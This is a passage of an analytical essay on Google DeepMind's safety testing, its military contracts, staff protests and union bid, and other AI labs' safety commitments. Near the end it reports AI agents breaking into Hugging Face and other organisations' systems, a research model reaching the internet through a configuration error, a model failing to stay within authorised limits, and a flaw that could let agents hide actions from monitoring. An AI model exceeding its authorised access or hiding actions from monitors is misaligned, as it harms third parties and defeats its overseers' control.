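Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to make coding a priority. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Some company sources told Axios that low morale contributed. A Google spokesperson said in August that the model was in testing, which could include safety tests, but acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding and at tasks that a model carries out on its own.

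Poor performance is therefore the most likely explanation. A company that drops a model because it would disappoint customers is protecting its sales, and nothing suggests it would also drop an excellent but dangerous one. The case does show that Google's deadlines can move. Its managers let three pass in one summer when they thought the product was not good enough, so they could also delay a release four weeks for a safety test if they thought it mattered as much.

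Safety is a more plausible reason for Google's initial limits on access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. That July, Google had already limited the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds weaknesses in software. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), two Google security leaders said they did this because the technology could help attackers as well as defenders, and they wanted defenders to have "a head start".

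A restricted release can also be good business. Flash Cyber helped Google catch up with Anthropic, which was ahead in automated code defence. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google offers advanced Gemini models to a "trusted group" that includes customers of its cloud service, who may pay well for early access. Google was also short of chips in 2026, and a model with few users needs fewer of them. Public alarm may also have played a part, since OpenAI had paused some of its training a few days before the Argon announcement.

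A restricted release may also involve less testing. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Limited access could therefore mean that Google tested Argon thoroughly and found something worrying, or that it released the model early to a few users and planned to finish the tests later. The date on Argon's card, 13 October, does not show which, because it is when Google last changed the card, and an earlier version may have come out with the model.

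Google could clear up whether it limited access for safety by explaining what had to happen before it let more people in. Safety was at least part of the reason if Google was waiting for new safeguards to pass a test, but if it was waiting for more chips, it would have limited access to a harmless model in much the same way.

### How outside graders rate Google

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Google DeepMind's grade rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a C− in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, while Meta and xAI got grades in the D range.

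SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, took a less favourable view. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, a lower score than in October 2024. Meta got 22 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Anthropic 35 percent.

The two organisations therefore disagreed about whether Google was improving over much the same period. They measure different things, but both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly, and one with an impressive policy may score well even if its staff rush the tests. The grades are useful for comparing companies' promises and openness, but they cannot show how a deadline affected a particular launch.

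### The dates Google would have to publish

Google could show how deadlines affect its safety testing by publishing a few facts about each release. The most useful would be the launch date it had planned three months earlier, the days and staff hours it spent on safety tests, and the date the Launch Review forum approved the model. Google already has these dates, and they would reveal very little about how its models work.

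Researchers could then compare launches under different amounts of pressure. Gemini briefly led its rivals in November 2025 and trailed them in the summer of 2026. Suppose Google spent 40 days testing a flagship model when it was ahead and 15 days testing a similar one when it was behind. That would be good evidence that competition shortens tests, unless automation had made them faster. Comparing staff hours and the number of dangerous capabilities tested would help rule out automation as the explanation. The small Flash models would need a separate comparison because they may need less testing.

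The number of days spent on testing would still not show whether test results could change a launch decision. To show that, Google would have to publish how many launches it had postponed or restricted because of a test result, and which models had crossed an alert threshold. If no model in 20 launches had crossed one, the absence of safety delays would be no cause for concern. If several had and Google had launched them all on schedule, it would need to show that their safeguards had been ready in time.

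## Whether staff can hold a company to a promise about weapons and surveillance

Even a thoroughly tested model can help an army choose targets or a government track its critics. DeepMind's founders therefore wanted promises about both how Google would use their technology and who would oversee it. According to Mallaby, Google agreed as part of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind to keep the lab's technology out of weapons and surveillance.

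The wording of the promise is not public, and accounts of its scope differ. Turner (2026), in *why i left google deepmind*, quotes an interview in which a journalist told Hassabis that the contract had ruled out all military purposes, and Hassabis did not dispute it. A ban on all military use would stop Google from selling software that schedules an army's deliveries, while a ban on weapons and surveillance would probably allow the sale.

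The promise covered only DeepMind's technology, which had few practical uses in 2014. After the 2023 merger with Google Brain, the same lab built Gemini, so Google had to either keep its main AI product out of weapons and surveillance or set the promise aside.

### How staff won in 2018

Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, in 2017. Most employees learned of it early the next year. More than 4,000 signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

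Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week later. They ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Google might not have won the contract anyway, so the principles may have cost it less than the size of the contract suggests.

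Google's staff could change only what their own employer did, and other companies continued Maven after the protest. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the American military has since used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

### Project Nimbus and the DeepMind letter

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has said that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Israeli officials have credited Google's cloud with impressive results in combat in Gaza. Both statements could be true, since a customer can use a general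 cloud service for purposes its supplier did not intend.

Google fired 28 employees in April 2024 over protests against Nimbus, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Some had occupied Google offices, and the company said they had disrupted other people's work. Google therefore fired them at least partly for their conduct, but their colleagues could still see that protest had become riskier than in 2018.

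The next month, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter to their leaders. *TIME* magazine revealed the letter that August. The signatories wanted DeepMind to investigate whether militaries were using its technology through Google's cloud, cut off any military users, and set up a body to prevent such use in the future. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Four employees told *TIME* that they had seen no meaningful response.

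Ibrahim's assurance was narrower than the promise Mallaby describes. A lab can truthfully say that it designs nothing for weapons even if a customer of its parent company uses one of the lab's models in a targeting system.

### Why Google removed its pledge

On 4 February 2025, about eight months after Ibrahim spoke, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In a joint post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it. They also wrote that companies and governments that valued freedom and human rights should work together on AI that supports national security.

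Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and it weighs a project's likely benefits against its risks. In the interview Turner quotes, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harm.

He was partly right, because the 2018 principles did contain such a test. But they also named weapons and surveillance that Google would not build whatever the benefits, and Hassabis had just helped remove that part. Turner objects that a promise to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, since it rules nothing out in advance. The change also made it much harder for staff to show that Google had broken its promise. In 2018 they could compare a project with the list of banned technologies, but they can't check a judgement about benefits and harms without knowing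 what a customer plans to do.

### What the Pentagon agreement allows

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its sales to military contractors, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms comparable to those Google agreed to, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

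Google's April agreement covers "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Turner considers the limits non-binding because of the words "should not". A court might give the limits some weight, but only if a dispute reached it. Google's employees are not parties to the contract and could not sue over it. Google could complain only about uses it knew of, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher at the lab, told the BBC that the company seemed to see little of how the Pentagon used its models. In practice, enforcement falls to the Pentagon's own lawyers, and to Congress and the courts if they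 find out about a problem.

The Pentagon also has much of the say over what counts as "appropriate" human oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that nobody can properly check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. An officer's approval of each one might still count as human oversight. There is no public evidence that Google's models have selected targets on their own.

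The agreement may also affect Google's other safety commitments. Google's Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on servers cut off from Google, where Google's staff could not do this. He is guessing about the set-up, but classified networks are normally isolated. If he is right, the monitoring would depend on military staff who may not be trained for it.

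### What Turner's campaign achieved

Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the agreement, thought Google could easily ignore a petition or replace a hundred ordinary engineers. He tried to persuade a few people whom Google could not easily lose, above all Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist. In late February he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the staff's red lines.

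In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The *New York Times* then reported that some American officials had become more reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Maven and feared the company might back out again. Dean and almost half of the Google signatories had learned of the brief through Turner, so his campaign probably contributed to that reluctance.

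Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for binding limits, under which an advisory board of seven senior employees would review military contracts. Google could overrule the board but would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report that it had done so. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did. Senior managers told him not to worry because Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

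More than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work just before Google agreed to do such work. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI had signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons earlier in the year.

Turner was a participant, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations. He does not know what Dean said to Pichai. Because the contract contains nothing binding, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could also have made the threat and Google ignored it. Dean left in August to start a company, and Google has not linked his departure to the deal.

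### Why petitions lost their force

The 2018 letter had far more support. Its signatories made up almost 5 percent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, while the 600 who signed in April 2026 were about 0.3 percent of more than 180,000. Some employees who agreed in 2026 may have been afraid to sign after the Nimbus dismissals, but managers can respond only to the support they see.

Giving way to staff also cost Google little in 2018. Greene reportedly valued the Maven contract at $9 million, less than 1% of the total for Nimbus. By 2026 a refusal could have cost Google other government business, because the Pentagon had shown with Anthropic how it might treat a company that refused. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated in 2025 that Google had changed its policy out of fear of the Trump administration, though he admitted he had no inside information.

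Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though other companies were willing to take it over. Competition alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why Google acted differently later, when rivals were again ready to supply whatever it refused.

Changes in the contracts make protest harder. Maven was a single project with a purpose that employees could describe in a sentence. Under the 2026 agreement, the Pentagon can put Gemini to new uses without asking Google, so staff may never learn of uses they would object to.

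### The union bid in London

Some of DeepMind's British staff decided that they needed legal rights. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union's members at the lab voted on a bid for recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union, and 98 percent of those who voted backed it. Only union members took part, so the result shows little about what the rest of the staff wanted.

The staff want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They have discussed "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve Gemini.

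Google declined to voluntarily recognise the union and its partner, Unite. It agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, but they failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*. A union official accused managers of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

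By 1 December the staff expected a vote soon. The union would represent 1,200 employees according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, or about 1,000 according to *WIRED*. A simple majority of the votes cast would be enough, though the organisers hope more than half the staff will vote.

Even if staff win union recognition, Google need not discuss its military contracts with them. Google argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law largely supports this. An employer ordered to recognise a union must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add more.

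A strike might put more pressure on Google, but British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as their pay, conditions or duties. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with the Pentagon could fall outside that protection. A strike for the right to refuse military work is more likely to be protected because it concerns the employees' own duties.

Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, argues that its members have unusual leverage because few people can do their jobs. That is plausible for the researchers who lead Gemini's development, if they join, but may be less so for other staff. Gemini's engineers in California could also keep working during a strike in London.

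Unions are also finding it easier to reach Google's staff. After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Two resignations and a lifetime clause

Kirsch resigned in October 2026 because he doubted that Google could oversee military uses of its technology. Later that month Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had been active in the union campaign, left after three years at the lab. She told the BBC on 21 October that Google's growing military work made her ashamed to work there.

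When employees resign in protest, they lose their influence over colleagues and managers. An anonymous employee told the BBC that continued departures could lead to a "changing of the guard", in which newcomers who accept military work replace those who oppose it. Google would then face less opposition to its next contract.

Liguori's and Kirsch's disclosures about their contracts had a quicker effect than their objections to the Pentagon deal. Liguori said she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google. The same day, Kirsch posted the non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He had formally complained about it to Google in September, without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

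Current staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. On 30 October a Google executive told employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson announced that contracts for new hires no longer restricted criticism after they left.

Neither statement changed the contracts of existing staff, which still bar them from criticising Google while they work there and still contain the clause that applies after they leave. A former employee who relied on the October assurance could probably cite it in court, but it would protect them less than an amended contract, and Google's managers might change their minds. New hires may also still face restrictions during their employment.

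Steinhorn reports that Google is considering changing existing contracts, though Google has not announced this. In 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from similar clauses after the news site Vox exposed them.

Google says that employees can raise concerns through dedicated internal channels and that it forbids retaliation. Those channels may work for a problem that managers want to fix, but they are less useful to someone who objects to a contract the chief executive has approved.

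### What whistleblower law protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a "protected disclosure". Google therefore cannot use the lifetime clause to stop such a disclosure, even if the contract makes no exception for it.

To qualify, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. The information must tend to show wrongdoing of a listed kind, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to hide one of these. The wrongdoing can be outside Britain. Workers can most easily go to their employer or an official regulator. To go to the press, they usually need to have told their employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be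 reasonable in the circumstances.

California's SB 53 protects a smaller group, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them only when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's other requirements, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct to the authorities.

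The table applies the two laws to four things that an employee might want to reveal.

| What the employee reveals | Britain, section 43J | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hid tests showing that a model could help build a chemical weapon | Probably protected; stricter conditions for going to the press | Protected for safety staff, but not if they go to the press |
| The company broke its published safety framework | Protected if this breached a legal duty or endangered people | Protected for safety staff if the framework falls under SB 53 |
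| The employee thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is immoral | Not protected, because this is an opinion | Not protected |
| Secret details of a military operation that used the model | Not protected if revealing them is a crime | Not protected if the operation was lawful |

Much of what Liguori told the BBC was opinion about lawful contracts, so section 43J would probably not have covered it. SB 53 would not have helped Turner in California either, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Both laws mainly help employees who have evidence of a hidden danger or an illegal act, but a company can break a moral promise to its staff without doing anything illegal.

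Employees may not want to risk a legal dispute even when the law favors them. One told the *Washington Post* that if Google could not enforce the clause, the clause must be meant to intimidate people.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called for a collective slowdown in AI development. Asking companies to slow down together avoids the usual objection that a company acting alone will lose business to its rivals.

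Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal, and Hassabis supported it. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak, since they knew that many of their employees agreed. But the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July gave Amodei another reason to speak.

The letter does not seem to have slowed Google, which kept releasing new versions of Gemini Flash every few weeks. *Pacing the Frontier* concerned the speed of development, so a company could have done everything the signatories wanted and still had its Pentagon contract.

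### Google's defence

Google's strongest argument is that democracies need capable AI to defend themselves. Hassabis said the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would prevail. If authoritarian governments put AI into their armed forces and democratic ones cannot buy the best models, people in democracies will be less safe. Hassabis added that working with governments helps Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

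A further argument in Google's favour is that voters can't remove its managers or researchers the way they can remove a government. A company that decides which lawful military operations may use its software takes over part of a decision that belongs to elected politicians.

Google says it checks its public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. In April a spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google told its staff that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security.

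Some evidence suggests that Google's reviews can stop a project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, which may also have been true.

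Reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. But when they approve a contract that allows any lawful use, they have to judge uses that nobody has described to them. Turner accepts that democracies may need military AI, but he argues that Google could have supplied it under binding limits, with a neutral auditor to check compliance. Anthropic's experience suggests that Google might have lost the contract by insisting on this.

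### A broken promise and a bad policy

If the 2014 agreement banned all military use, as Hassabis's interviewer described it, Google has almost certainly abandoned it. If it banned only weapons and surveillance, as in Mallaby's account, whether Google has broken it depends on what the American and Israeli militaries have done with Google's technology, and most of that is secret.

The people Google made the promise to could release the company from it. Hassabis was one of them, and he helped write the 2025 principles. His consent might settle the matter between him and Google, but not for employees who joined the lab because of the promise and had no say in its removal. They have a moral complaint, though probably not a legal one.

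The 2018 principles were a published policy that Google could change by itself. It changed them fourteen months before it signed the Pentagon agreement, so the agreement did not breach the policy then in force. Some people call the change a betrayal because Google dropped the rule before it became hard to keep.

The 2018 letter against lethal autonomous weapons is harder for Google to explain. Hassabis and Dean signed it, and so did DeepMind as an organisation, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons. Supplying a general-purpose model may not be the same as building a weapon, but Turner argues that a company does not escape responsibility by arranging not to know how its customer uses the model. He wants the signatories to explain how the pledge fits the contract or withdraw the pledge.

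Whether Google broke a promise is a separate question from whether its new policy is wrong. A company may have good reason to break a promise if the world changes enough, and it may still do harm while keeping its word. Someone could support the agreement because they think American law and military oversight are adequate, yet still believe that Google misled its staff. Even if Google had never promised anything, people who think the law has fallen behind AI could oppose the agreement.

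### Whether staff pressure still works

A union victory in London would show how many employees want collective representation, but not whether Google will listen to them about weapons. The negotiations afterwards would reveal more about that. The law does not oblige Google to discuss a right to refuse military projects. If Google gave employees that right, they would have won something that petitions had not.

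Google may also amend its existing contracts to remove the lifetime clause. That would be good evidence that public criticism works when a demand embarrasses the company and costs it little money, but much weaker evidence that it works when contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake.

Google's next large military contract will be a better test of whether employees still have real influence over the company. They would if Google refused the contract or obtained enforceable limits, and internal records showed that managers changed course after staff objected. The records would also need to rule out other reasons, such as a low price or a shortage of chips.

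Turner's theory remains untested, because nobody outside Google knows of a case since 2018 in which several of its leading researchers jointly threatened to resign over a military contract. If researchers essential to Gemini made that threat and Google signed anyway, it would be hard to argue that any other employees could have stopped the contract.

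## Whether the parent company or competition is the cause

When Google drops a safety commitment, its critics tend to blame its commercial interests, while its leaders tend to blame competition. The remedy depends on who is right. If parent companies are the main problem, founders should refuse to sell their labs and regulators should look harder at such sales. If competition is, independent labs will break their promises too, and a rule that binds every competitor would do more good.

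OpenAI and Anthropic face the same competition as the labs inside Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, but have no parent company. If parent companies are the main reason labs weaken their safety commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept theirs better. If competition is the main reason, both kinds of lab should have weakened theirs at similar times, when rivals were close. Comparing them requires knowing what each lab promised, who could change the promise, what pressure the lab faced and what it then did.

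### Meta's open models and its delayed one

Meta founded its research lab FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, and for about a decade the lab published most of its work. From 2023 Meta let outsiders download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later, after setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up with rivals, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights, though Meta still releases some models openly.

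FAIR could not prevent this because it was a division of Meta, which Zuckerberg controls. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start his own company. Meta seems to have supported its lab's principles only while they did not hurt its business, but OpenAI had earlier made much the same retreat without a parent company. It promised in 2015 to share its research widely, and in March 2023 it withheld the size and training method of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Both companies had a valid safety argument, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them, but both also became more secretive once their models were worth a lot of money.

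In its February 2025 frontier safety policy, Meta promised to hold back any model that posed a high risk of helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and to stop developing any that posed a critical risk. It counts a risk as critical only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model could stop qualifying once a rival's model offered the same help. Meta can change the policy on its own, and there is no public record of a Meta model triggering either promise.

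In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed a Muse model by several months for more safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that every lab has the duty and the incentive to move at a safe pace. If his account is right, a lab inside a large company accepted a long delay while trying to catch up with competitors, the opposite of what critics of parent companies would predict. Meta's advertising business could fund the delay, and shareholders could not vote Zuckerberg out over it.

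Zuckerberg's account is hard to check because Meta has not published the original launch date or the test results. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado because it performed worse than its rivals. Zuckerberg may have been describing a different delay, or giving a more flattering reason for this one.

Meta was less careful that summer with Muse Image, which by default let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts. Actors and their union objected, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*).

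### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025. He promised a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Microsoft can withdraw this pledge at any time. That may not trouble Suleyman, who had come to trust influence more than written structures. Microsoft's own models have not been among the leaders, so it has probably not had to choose between the pledge and a product it badly wanted to sell.

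Microsoft broke an earlier commitment in late 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without going through the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft was then preparing a new version of its Bing search engine to challenge Google. Keach Hagey reports in her book *The Optimist* (2025) that one of OpenAI's directors heard about the breach from an employee in passing, after a long board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

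Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and customer, not its parent. It could bypass the board because it had a copy of the model and its own product to launch. A lab's founders can therefore lose control of how others use their technology by licensing a model to a partner that wants to launch quickly, as well as by selling the company.

In 2023, Amazon formed a unit to build AGI. In February 2025, it published a frontier safety policy, promising not to release a model that passed a critical threshold without suitable safeguards. Amazon can change the policy on its own, and no public case has tested it. The company may feel less pressure than Google to rush its own models, because it earns money from Anthropic's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over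 ten years.

### xAI broke its promises before it had a parent

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. The company had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. The public did not learn of the change until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and said it would finish the policy within three months, but it took six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card, and published one the following month. SpaceX did not buy xAI until February 2026, so a parent company did not cause these delays.

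xAI is the best evidence that independence alone doesn't protect a safety commitment. But it was never independent in the sense that DeepMind's founders wanted, because Musk controlled it from the start and no outsider had a veto. The people who argue for binding structures could fairly say that xAI had the same weakness as a lab inside Google, in that one party could change every promise. SpaceX's purchase then changed little about who was in charge, since Musk controls SpaceX too.

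### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, agreed in September 2026 to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale is a useful example even though Hugging Face is not a frontier lab, because Nvidia made specific public promises before taking control.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and to every maker's chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the deal, three of the commitments appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: an open platform, free uploading and downloading, and support for other companies' chips. The filing omits the promise not to require Nvidia's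 own chips. Nvidia published that promise on its corporate blog, so it was more than Huang's personal opinion, but a company risks less by breaking a promise in a blog post than by misleading investors.

Ten weeks later, in November, NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board with immediate effect. The promises now fall to a successor who did not make them.

Nvidia could also keep its word and still favour its own products. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that the company could make models on Hugging Face run fastest on Nvidia chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. According to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026), he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. DeepMind's founders also sold to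 a company whose power worried them, but they bargained for an ethics board. There are no reports that Delangue obtained anything similar.

The sale should close in the first half of 2027, and until then nobody can say whether Nvidia will keep its promises.

### OpenAI's board, its chips and its pauses

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then gave in and agreed to reinstate him within five days. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, so employees could take Microsoft's offer of jobs seriously. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

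OpenAI had no parent company, but its board still reinstated Sam Altman under pressure from an investor and from staff. It is unclear whether this broke a safety commitment. The directors had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them, and a law firm that OpenAI later hired concluded that they had not acted out of concern about product safety.

A clearer example is OpenAI's promise in July 2023, four months before the dismissal, to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team was to use it over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. OpenAI had just closed the team, less than a year after announcing it. The managers who made the promise could break it without anyone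 else's approval, much as Google's managers decide which of their researchers wait for chips.

OpenAI's record in 2026 looks better. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

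OpenAI probably gave up revenue by shelving that model while competing with Anthropic and Google. The pauses are weaker evidence, because both followed serious incidents that the company could hardly ignore. Hugging Face had reported the July attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

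### Anthropic drops a promise and then does what it had promised

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose most of the directors.

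Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *TIME* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead. No parent company forced the change, and neither the board nor the trust prevented it, though the trustees may have agreed with the reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that competition can undo a promise at a lab that no larger company owns, although a company has a motive to blame its rivals for a decision that also suits its business.

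Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It also delayed the initial training of its next main model. Anthropic first disclosed this delay among the risks to investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company delayed the training by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

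On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The two announcements probably describe the same delay.

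*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 would give up about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay in 2025.

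Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for its delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the share sale. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

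Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, WPXI reported. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to the delay, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and index funds had to buy the shares.

Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He says it lost a significant part of its lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has sometimes accepted short-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

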